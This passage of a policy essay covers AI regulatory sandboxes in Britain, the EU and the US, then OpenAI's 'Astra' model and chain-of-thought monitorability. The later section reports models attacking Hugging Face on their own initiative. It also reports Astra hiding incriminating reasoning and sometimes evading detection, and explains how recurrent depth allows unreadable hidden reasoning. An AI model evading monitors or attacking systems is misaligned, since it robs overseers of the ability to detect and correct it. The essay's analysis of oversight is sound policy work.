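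The 39 percent of notes with at least one fault is less alarming than it sounds, because only 2.9 percent of passages were at fault and a note contains many passages. If a note had 17 passages and faults fell at random, the chance of at least one fault would be 1 − 0.971¹⁷, or 39 percent. Some faults were also mild. For example, one note recorded advice to seek help if symptoms worsened, which the doctor had never given. The count also depends on a language model's judgment, so it has the same circularity that the MHRA had noticed in the pilot.

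TORTUS relies on doctors to catch the remaining errors. With both safeguards on, about 99 percent of passages were supported by the transcript or the doctor's own typed notes, so a doctor might read several notes in a row without finding a mistake. Experts at the MHRA's workshops expected users to check less carefully as they came to trust a product. A safeguard that depends on human attention can therefore weaken even if the software doesn't change.

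### Swapping the model inside a device

NHS England, which runs England's health service, used the Safe Summarisation tool to test a change control plan. The tool runs on an outside supplier's model, so the team tested a model change by replacing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the newer Sonnet 4.6 and comparing the summaries.

Before the swap, the team rated how far the two models differed in training, safety measures, depth of reasoning and internal structure. Anthropic does not publish the detailed structure of its models, so the team relied on public information. It rated the structural risk low, reasoning that recent improvements were aimed at tasks such as coding and planning. This was a sensible guess, made without inspecting the architecture.

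The new model's summaries were more complete and more concise but harder to read. The swap did not fully meet the team's expectation that no measure would get significantly worse. The monitoring detected the change, but a person still had to decide whether the extra detail was worth the denser prose.

In another test, the monitoring failed to detect an imaginary new disease that the team introduced halfway through a month of artificial notes. The summarising model inferred what it could from the surrounding text, and the disease was also new to the model grading the summaries. Quality dropped visibly only after the team removed the symptoms and other context from the notes. The team also ran the same notes through the system 500 times and found that the completeness score varied widely, so a small real decline could easily go undetected.

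NHS England judged its plan plausible but unproven in live use. It also noted that no single test can address the risk that many small permitted changes could add up to a device quite unlike the original.

### What changed, and who checked

Britain had no legal provision for change control plans during these tests. The government has since published draft regulations that would add one. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, reported that the proposed rules would be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027. The draft appeared while the MHRA was still writing up phase 2, so the phase 2 findings are very unlikely to have prompted it. The draft provision covers only products that an approved body oversees. TORTUS is a self-certified Class I device, and NHS England intends to certify Safe Summarisation the same way, so the rules would not cover the plan that NHS England tested.

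The Airlock has influenced policy less directly, through the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA. Of 761 responses to the Commission's call for evidence, 73 percent disagreed that current rules are sufficient (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). In September 2026 the Commission recommended staged authorisation for new AI models, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compared to learner drivers' L-plates. The government has promised to respond.

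There is less evidence that the scheme changed products. The phase 2 report describes no redesign that the MHRA demanded, and TORTUS's maker mainly gained a way to measure a problem in software it was already selling. That may be reasonable for a scheme meant to teach the regulator, but it makes the benefit to patients hard to see.

The MHRA hired the research agency Woodnewton to evaluate phase 2. Woodnewton interviewed and surveyed participants and observed some of the work. Participants were very satisfied but wanted phase 2 to produce clearer guidance. Some found the workshops too theoretical, and technical experts thought that testing needed six to twelve months. The evaluation did not measure whether the products became safer, and no one has published an independent replication of the developers' results.

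Capture looks unlikely at this stage, since the scheme grants no approvals and the health department pays for it. But the developers have a stake in the rules that follow. TORTUS's maker hopes its work will inform guidance for similar products, much as Daedalean helped to write the method for judging its own. Ministers add to the pressure because they want regulators to support growth and be less averse to risk. The third phase, which the MHRA opened in October 2026 with £3.6 million over three years, will focus on monitoring devices after release.

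### General models and systems that keep learning

Device law starts from a product's intended purpose, meaning what its maker says it is for. A general chatbot has no single purpose, and its maker may never mention medicine while millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The MHRA has no authority over a product that does not count as a medical device. Workshop participants found the boundary hard to draw even for Numan's weight-loss assistant. They accepted general diet advice as wellness support, but not explanations of a patient's own blood results.

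Mental health is the most pressing example. On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, announced a separate sandbox in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). The sandbox is part of a wider programme funded by the medical charity Wellcome. The announcement cites research in which 37 percent of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. According to the announcement, some of these chatbots may be medical devices while others may not. The sandbox is still taking applications. Developers who volunteer will probably have built something for mental health, so regulators may learn little from it about the general chatbots that people already use.

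Systems that keep learning are even harder to regulate. The FDA's guidance allows automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals, but the maker must still define the changes and the tests in advance. The tests need cases with known answers, and a hospital would need about 1,000 of them to reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 95 to 93 percent. If a device changed itself every night, the hospital would seldom collect that many between versions.

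EASA avoids this difficulty by accepting only frozen networks, but freezing is not always enough. Numan's workshop considered an assistant that remembers a user's symptoms and test results over months. Its answers can change as the record grows, even if the model's weights stay the same. The MHRA observed that memory used to personalise a chat may be technically identical to memory used to monitor a patient, although the law may treat the two differently.

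## Sandboxes written into AI law in Europe and the United States

The FCA and the MHRA set up their sandboxes as agency policy. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, instead requires every member state to have one for AI. In the United States, a senator has proposed a federal scheme, and Utah and Texas have passed laws creating their own. These schemes differ in purpose. A sandbox can let officials study a product while its developer can still change it, or it can lift rules that hinder the developer.

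### What the AI Act requires

Articles 57 to 60 of the EU AI Act cover sandboxes and tests on the public. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives their wording as amended by a July 2026 law.

Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one national sandbox, which it can run alone, share with other states or provide by joining an existing one. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for supervising AI, may open another at EU level. That sandbox would mainly take systems whose provider, or another company in its corporate group, also built the underlying general-purpose model.

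A firm may enter a sandbox while it is still developing or training its system, so officials could in principle question the architecture before the firm pays for the main training run. It must enter before the system goes on the market. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that calling a product a "beta" makes no difference, because free supply can also count as release. Entry is voluntary and is not limited to the Act's "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

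The firm and the authority agree on a plan with safeguards and a time limit. The authority must then offer guidance on how to meet the Act's requirements and supervise the work to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The firm must reduce any significant risk the authority finds, and the authority can stop the test if no effective remedy exists.

A firm in a sandbox that keeps to its plan and follows the guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act. It gets the same protection under other laws only if the authority responsible for them took an active part in the sandbox and gave guidance. The firm is still liable for any damage it causes to others. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected qualified people during a supervised test, its maker could avoid a fine but lose a lawsuit. Some critics think this liability will deter developers from joining, according to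 The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the firm's activities and their results. The firm can use it to show compliance with the Act, and the bodies that check compliance must take it "positively into account" to speed up their work. As with scientific advice on drugs, assessors may hesitate to reject a design that a public authority has already guided. The exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree, but authorities must publish yearly reports, or summaries of them, covering incidents and lessons learned.

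Article 58 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to write common rules for running the sandboxes. Authorities must answer applicants within three months, and small firms normally pay nothing. Taking part in one country's sandbox must carry the same legal effects throughout the EU.

A drawback of that last rule is that developers might choose the least strict sandbox, as Marcelin (2026) warns in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament. Reactor vendors in Britain cannot make a similar choice.

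Article 59 is the part of the Act that comes closest to lifting a rule. It lets firms reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only to build certain systems in the public interest, in fields such as health or energy. Firms must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the personal data isolated and delete it afterwards.

A provider can also test a high-risk system on the public outside a sandbox, under Article 60. An authority must approve the test plan, but if the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision. Participants normally have to consent, someone must be able to reverse the system's decisions, and the test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more.

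### The new deadline and the sandboxes now running

The Act originally required the national sandboxes to be working by 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2027. It also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules.

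The timetable leaves little time for early engagement. If a sandbox opened on the last permitted day and took the full three months to answer a firm, the answer would come on 2 November 2027, a month before the duties on hiring systems begin. The firm would probably have finished its design by then. Under the original timetable, though, the sandboxes and those duties would have started on the same day.

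In May 2026 only one of the 27 EU member states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, which also found only one, in Spain, and five more countries building theirs. Other counts are higher. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) lists Denmark's sandbox as operational, and *Unlocking Innovation* describes one run by Luxembourg's data protection authority that focuses on legal guidance.

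The counts probably differ because some include schemes that advise on privacy law, while others include only sandboxes that test compliance with the AI Act. A sandbox that offers only legal guidance is closer to an innovation hub, as that term is used in British finance.

### Spain's pilot and Norway's privacy sandbox

Spain announced its pilot sandbox in 2022, before the Act became law. Under a royal decree of November 2023, firms apply the planned requirements for high-risk AI to their own systems and then assess their own compliance. The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. That December the Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA, published guidelines on how to comply with the Act, based on the pilot.

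Spain's main result so far is therefore better guidance, which reaches firms that never took part in the pilot. In *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita*, Hidalgo (2026), who directs AI policy at the Spanish digital industry association Adigital, likewise presents sandboxes as a way to improve support for firms without relaxing the rules. But Marcelin's account of the pilot mentions no system that its developer redesigned, and self-assessment makes it harder to credit any change to the regulator.

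Norway, which is outside the EU but applies EU privacy law, offers more evidence on design. Its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run an AI sandbox since 2021. The authority cannot exempt anyone from the law, so it works through the legal problems with each participant and publishes a final report.

One participant, the security company Secure Practice, wanted to profile employees by how likely they were to fall for fraudulent emails, so that each could get suitable training. The danger was that an employer might use the profiles to judge its staff, so the project decided to show employers only group figures and not individual results. This is a choice about architecture because it determines where information flows, and it is easy to make before customers rely on individual scores. Secure Practice may already have been leaning towards this design, so it can't be credited entirely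 to the sandbox.

In another project, Norway's welfare agency, NAV, wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave, to help staff decide whether to call a meeting about their return to work. The sandbox found that NAV could probably use such predictions to support its decisions, but it was much less certain that NAV could lawfully train the model on past claimants' records. Because the obstacle was the training data, adjusting the finished model could not have removed it.

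It is hard to find a change in either country as well documented as the one British inspectors obtained in the EPR's control system. Neither sandbox can withhold an approval the developer needs, as ONR could. Anyone can read Norway's reports, which is an advantage over the EU scheme.

### The 2026 recommendation on sandboxes

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a recommendation on sandboxes in every field, alongside a proposed European Innovation Act. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, concedes that the recommendation looks like a modest effort at coordination but reads it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

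*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that member states agreed common principles for sandboxes on 4 December. Under these principles, sandboxes should set clear conditions for entry, liability and exit, have procedures for stopping harmful experiments, and make it easier to run tests across borders. The principles also cover how to collect and evaluate results, which national schemes have often neglected.

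The principles allow a sandbox to include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. That goes further than the AI Act, which mostly leaves the rules in place and removes the fines. However, a recommendation is not binding and cannot by itself give a national authority the power to waive EU law.

### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

The purpose of the American proposal is to grant exemptions. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework* (2025). The bill went to that committee and does not appear to have moved since.

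A company would ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive or modify a federal rule. The waiver could cover testing a product or offering it temporarily to the public, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*. The applicant would have to describe the benefits and risks, and how it would reduce the risks. OSTP would then consult the agency that enforces the rule.

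Public Citizen, which opposes the bill, notes that a waiver would take effect automatically if the agency did not act on an application within 90 days, and that OSTP's director could overrule a refusal. A waiver would last up to two years, with extensions possible up to a total of ten. The American Prospect adds that the director could also submit applications, so one official could both propose a waiver and override the agency that objected to it.

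The bill also defines some risks more broadly than others. Health and safety risks are broad, but "risk of economic damage" means likely physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, according to Legisletter's *S. 2750*. A lending model that overcharged a borrower would not cause such damage, though the bill also has applicants address the risk of scams.

Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal based on the results, and Congress would vote on the list under a fast-track procedure.

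### The case for waivers and the case against

Cruz argues that old rules needlessly hold back AI and that a sandbox would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, to build, to compete" within limits, according to IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports the bill, compares the scheme to clinical trials, but ones that would show which regulations protect people and which only slow progress.

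Some of the rules that industry wants to relax assume a world without AI. Lawfare mentions transport regulations that presume a human operator. It also reports that the US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the rule that lenders must explain why they refused credit, because some AI models are hard to interpret.

The main recent criticism is *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published on 22 September 2026. In it, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner call the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" under the guise of promoting innovation. Goodwin had earlier objected in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that OSTP could give individual businesses nearly limitless exemptions with little oversight. The conservative site American Thinker also criticized the bill. Its *Who gets to play in the AI sandbox?*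 (2025) objected to giving one official with ties to the technology industry so much power, and preferred state sandboxes.

Supporters can reply that each waiver is temporary and that the company must agree to reduce the risks in return. They can also argue that a rule that forbids a product prevents anyone from learning whether it is harmful. This second argument is good where the rule does prevent a test. Gans's model of adoption supports it, since regulators in that model learn only through use.

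The comparison with clinical trials is weaker. A drug trial can show that the drug does harm. Under the bill, companies would pick the rules to test and would naturally pick the ones they wanted to escape. An agency might learn that a rule was unnecessary, but it would rarely learn that a rule was too weak, because companies have no reason to seek a waiver where rules are weak or missing.

The automatic approval is the most serious flaw. An agency that fell as far behind as the CFPB did with Upstart's model would grant waivers by default. In Europe, a test can also go ahead if the regulator doesn't respond, but consent, a short time limit and the other safeguards still apply.

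A similar idea has since appeared in the CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) identifies the provision as section 10509, on "AI Innovation Labs". In August 2026 civil rights, labour and consumer groups asked the Senate to remove the bill's sandbox provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026).

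### Utah and Texas

Since 2024, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has run a "learning laboratory" on chosen topics. It can sign agreements that reduce or delay penalties for a company while it tests a product. The office began with mental health, and one of its first agreements was with ElizaChat, a start-up building a chatbot for teenagers. In 2025 the state passed a law on mental health chatbots. Supporters of sandboxes hope for this sequence, in which officials study a new product before writing narrow rules.

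Utah also uses its agreements to let products go ahead. In January 2026 it allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew repeat prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If they found no errors in those 250, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent.

Texas created its sandbox in a broader AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026. A company can test a system for up to 36 months without some licences or approvals that state law otherwise requires, and the attorney general cannot prosecute it for breaking a rule the state has waived. The law's own bans, such as the one on AI meant to encourage self-harm, still apply. Participants report every quarter, and the state's technology department reports to the legislature each year and suggests changes to the law.

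### Which texts serve learning, and which serve relief

| Scheme | When a firm can enter | What the firm gains | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Before release, including during training | Guidance, an exit report and no fines if it follows the guidance | A test plan, results and a power to stop the test |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | For a test or a temporary offer | A waiver of federal rules for two to ten years | An application, and results that feed a list of rules to change |
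| Utah | For a test with users | Lower or later penalties | Test results on topics the office has chosen to study |
| Texas | For a test with users | A waiver of some state rules for up to 36 months | Quarterly reports |

The AI Act's sandbox scheme is mainly for learning about AI systems before lock-in. It admits systems before release, lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among its aims and keeps nearly all the rules in force. It also aims to help firms reach the market faster, and an authority eager to attract start-ups could prioritize that aim over learning.

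The SANDBOX Act mainly offers companies relief from regulation. It does not require a company to enter while its design can still change, and officials would learn more about the rules than about the technology. Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI* likewise describes it as a government-wide programme of enforcement discretion. Texas's sandbox also leans towards relief, with tighter limits and more regular reporting. Utah combines relief with learning, since its office chooses topics to study but offers companies leniency in exchange for access.

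Relief can even work against learning. Lenders who must explain each refusal have a reason to choose models they can explain. If the government waived that rule for ten years, lenders could build their business around models that nobody can interpret. They would then have to replace those models if the rule were restored, and they would have the money and a reason to resist.

Most firms that enter a national sandbox under the EU AI Act will have built their product on another company's model, as in the FCA's AI schemes, so officials will mostly examine instructions, data and safeguards. The Act provides for a regulator to work with a company that controls both the product and the model before release only in the AI Office's sandbox. The AI Office may open that sandbox but doesn't have to, small and medium-sized firms would get priority, and no developer would have to enter.

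## Recurrent depth: OpenAI's Astra and readable reasoning

The change that worried people in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was inside the model, which officials in a sandbox seldom get to examine. On 1 September 2026 the press reported that Astra used recurrent depth, the looped design that lets a model compute for longer before it writes its next word. OpenAI released Astra two days later and said the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, though the company does not attribute this to the loops. No public authority appears to have raised the design before the press did.

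### Why a reasoning model has to write things down

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer calculates with the results of the layers below it. When the top layer finishes, the model writes one word, or part of one, and the stack runs again on the longer text. A late layer's results can reach an early layer only through the word just written. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text.

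Suppose a problem takes 600 steps, each depending on the answer to the one before, and each layer of a model can do one step. A model with 60 layers needs ten passes, so it has to carry its progress forward in writing at least nine times. Real models write far more than this minimum, but the minimum stops them from solving the whole problem silently.

The resulting text is the model's chain of thought, and its monitorability is how well a reader can tell from it what the model is doing and why. The reader is usually another AI program that flags suspicious passages. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the text may be revealing. On hard problems, the model has to write out its reasoning. On easier ones, it may write out its plans anyway, though further training could remove this habit. They also warn that the text is never a complete record and that some harmful acts need little reasoning.

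Monitoring has proved useful in practice. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

### What the loops change

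Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation a model can carry out between one readable output and the next. Counted in layers, an ordinary 60-layer model has a depth of 60. If the developer makes it run its middle 40 layers three times, each word passes through 10 layers, then 120, then 10, and the depth rises to 140 with no added weights. The model could then solve the 600-step problem in five passes, with four written notes instead of nine.

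The looped model does as much calculation per word as a 140-layer model would, but the computer has to store only 60 layers, and the model may need fewer words. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the commercial appeal is better performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

The idea was public long before Astra. In February 2025, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, described a language model of this kind whose users could run the loop more times after training. Depth is partly a setting in such a model, so an inspector who approved it at one depth would have learned little about it at ten times that depth.

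A model with a fixed number of loops still has to write out its reasoning on long problems. It might not need to if it passed its internal results from one word to the next without turning them into text. A 60-layer model that did this over 1,000 words could carry out a chain of computation up to 60,000 layers long, with nothing to read in between. Researchers call such hidden reasoning "neuralese". OpenAI's staff deny that Astra does this, and the argument over Astra is largely about whether loops lead to neuralese.

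### From the 2025 request to the release

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations published a paper on monitorability. They listed new architectures among the threats to it and cited Geiping's model as an example. The group, which included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought. It also said that developers who release such a model should explain the decision in its system card, the safety report published with a model.

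OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, raised the concern that monitorability might be fragile to changes in training and to continued scaling. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, was more encouraging, because a model that cannot control what it writes is unlikely to be able to hide much.

Six months later, Astra had far more control over its written reasoning. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* came out first, relying on a person with knowledge of the model's development. On release day, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that monitorability had fallen compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. Astra controlled its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers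 pushed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and reported that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

Neither the overview nor the training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions recurrent depth. OpenAI can argue that the 2025 request did not apply, because it concerned architectures without a monitorable chain of thought and Astra still has one. But readers of the system card could not judge that argument, because they did not learn that OpenAI had made a decision about architecture.

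### A precedent, or a factor of two

The first reactions were severe. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. If OpenAI gains from using two or three loops, its rivals have a reason to try ten.

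Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He also said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4, its 2023 model. He agreed that monitorability was getting worse, but said the reasons did not depend on architecture.

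Pachocki's reply calmed some of the critics. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* collects many of the exchanges, including a post by Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the story very bad if true. Larsen then called it "great news" that the increase in depth seemed minor, and urged companies to go no further. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought the risk of a slide towards many loops was very serious.

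Pachocki's figure is reassuring if it is right, but outsiders can do little with it because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. If GPT-4 had 100, Astra's depth could be as high as 200. The figure also covers only one generation of models, and the next could be deeper. OpenAI promises in the system card not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are safe, but it does not state the limit.

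### Did the loops cause the decline?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well Astra solves competition mathematics without writing any reasoning. It reported the result as a time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, more than eight times Sol's 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra's result might be too high if some of the problems had been in its training data.

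*Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that general progress would have taken the figure to between five and nine minutes, and treats recurrent depth as one possible cause of the rest of the change. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability mainly to greater intelligence. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) provided evidence for both views. It found that models reason better without writing when the underlying model has lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Other parts of training, including reinforcement learning, could give models more control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

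*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post from December, compiles further evidence that lower perplexity goes with stronger unwritten reasoning, and treats looping as something that can add to such reasoning.

The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without loops and compare the two. Only a company with OpenAI's resources could do this at full scale, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison for Astra. Even if the loops account for little of the decline, regulators would still have reason to ask about them early. Loops are a deliberate choice that a company can reverse in its next model, whereas every developer wants the gains that come from better base models.

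### Who could have examined the design earlier

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed in 2025, a developer of the most capable models sends the office a report on each new one, including a high-level description of its architecture. The code also asks for information that affects how well safeguards work, such as a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that what the 2025 paper requested is thus filed with a named authority in Europe.

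The report is normally due when the model goes on the market, which is too late to influence its design. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of training computation, but the notice need not describe the architecture. The Commission also encourages informal cooperation during training, which an official could have used to ask OpenAI about loops while they were still relatively easy to change. OpenAI's filing on Astra is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what the office learned or when. Since 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's release, the Commission has been able to demand documents, require changes and fine developers of general-purpose models.

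The UK institute ran four brief sets of its own tests on Astra and found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It had no time for tests in which the model acts over many steps with tools, and it made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 percent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning did not arrive through the interface the institute was using. Its published results don't mention loops. The institute depends on companies for access and cannot delay a release.

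In the United States, review before release is also voluntary. The government's testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that give it access to major new models before and after release. Its stated priorities are demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A loss of readable reasoning makes these risks harder to notice but is not itself one of them. The system card's section on outside tests of monitorability covers only the British work.

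Evaluators working inside a laboratory could learn about a design before anyone has trained a large model on it, if their agreement covers research prototypes. Such arrangements were still new in autumn 2026, and OpenAI had settled Astra's design before they began. Outside researchers read OpenAI models' reasoning when they investigated the July attack, but they were studying what the models had done.

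Sector regulators come last. Like the FCA in its AI schemes, they mostly see finished products built on the model.

| Who | What they could see of Astra | When | Power over the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | A report that covers architecture, and documents on request | Normally at release | Can require changes and impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | The running model | Before release, for a limited time | None |
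| CAISI | The running model, if OpenAI agrees | Before or after release | None |
| Evaluators inside a laboratory | Whatever their agreement covers | Possibly during development | None, but they may publish findings |
| Sector regulators | A product built on the model | After release | Over the product only |

The authority with legal power therefore normally receives its information after every other body except the sector regulators, and the bodies that see a model earlier cannot require changes. All of them could have raised the subject from July 2025, when the paper appeared with a UK institute researcher as first author.

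### Redwood's disclosure plan

A week after the release, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, suggested a way to address this gap. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report regularly on the opaque serial depth of their advanced models. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including unreleased prototypes. A company could report each depth as a multiple of the depth of a model with publicly downloadable weights, calculated the same way.

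An outside evaluator would verify the figures. Redwood suggests that interviewing employees might be enough, without inspecting the architecture, provided that staff could also report false statements to the evaluator in confidence. Companies would share their evidence about monitorability with outside experts, who would run their own experiments and publish their findings, perhaps every six months and whenever a new design sharply increased depth. Each company would also publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning, and disclose roughly how much of its research computing and staff it devotes to them.

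Redwood includes prototypes partly because a company can abandon a design more easily early in research. Under this plan, outsiders would have seen a verified depth for Astra, or for the prototype before it, in a routine report. Instead, they got an unverified figure in a social media post hours after a leak.

The main weakness is that depth measures how long a hidden calculation can be, not how much the model achieves with it. A better base model can do more with the same number of layers, as OpenAI's November findings suggest. Redwood therefore proposes a second measure of whether a change improves a model's unwritten reasoning more than its general ability. Redwood also concedes that AI agents could share internal data in worrying ways with only a small increase in depth.

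Joshua Achiam of OpenAI raised a different objection, that disclosing technical methods spreads advanced capabilities to other developers, so the bar for disclosure should be very high. Redwood's plan partly avoids this problem, because a rival could not learn how to train a looped model from a multiple of 2.3, though it might learn that looping works. A company could instead report to an authority in confidence, as under the European code, but then outsiders could not check whether the authority had acted.

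The plan is also voluntary and gives no one the power to stop anything. The CFPB's experience with Upstart showed that reports help only if someone has the staff to analyse them.

### What readable reasoning costs

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer loses overall by keeping a model's reasoning monitorable. They argue that which policy is needed depends on how large this tax is compared with the benefit to society.

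An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that losing readable reasoning would do harm worth 10, of which 2 would fall on the developer itself. If keeping the reasoning readable costs the developer 1, it will do so voluntarily. If the cost is 4, the developer gains by giving it up but society loses 6 overall, so an agreement or a law would help. If the cost is 12, preserving readable reasoning is not worth it, and a government would do better to support other ways of checking models.

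Part of the tax comes from competition, since a company that bears it alone may lose customers to rivals that don't. An agreement among all the leading developers would remove that part. Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements, and outline ways to verify compliance with each. Whatever the size of the tax, they recommend that developers publish monitorability tests, that governments build the capacity to verify claims, and that researchers look for ways to monitor and control new architectures in case existing methods disappear.

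These are sensible precautions, but a government choosing between the stronger options would need to know how much each would reduce model performance, and nobody has published an estimate for recurrent depth. OpenAI is in the best position to make one. If it disclosed how much Astra's loops improved its performance, regulators could compare that gain with the loss in monitoring.

### Audits under the FRONTIER Act

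Some people on both sides of the Astra dispute wanted public oversight. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, compared the argument to debating companies' finances online with no audited accounts. He wanted independent experts to examine laboratories' architectural decisions and report their views to the government and the public. OpenAI's chief scientist likewise called for widely mandated safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after the release.

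A bill that could provide such audits was already before Congress. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July 2026 and came from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act. Its sponsor is the Republican Jay Obernolte, and its cosponsors include the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's main duties grow with the size of the developer and include model cards, risk management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill would also set a uniform national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

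Independent audits required by law would fix one weakness of Redwood's plan, because a company could not decline them. But none of the duties in that list concerns architecture, so an auditor checking whether a company followed its own risk plan might never ask how many times the model runs its layers. To help with a case like Astra, the audits would have to cover design decisions and take place before the main training run. Combining the bill's legal force with Redwood's reporting measures would make more sense than choosing between them.

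Neither is close to taking effect. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have become law since.

### The danger of freezing one architecture

An outright ban on recurrent depth would be easy to state, but a developer could still build an ordinary model with 140 layers and the same opaque serial depth as the looped one. A limit on depth would treat the two alike, but any particular number would be arbitrary and would do nothing about better base models.

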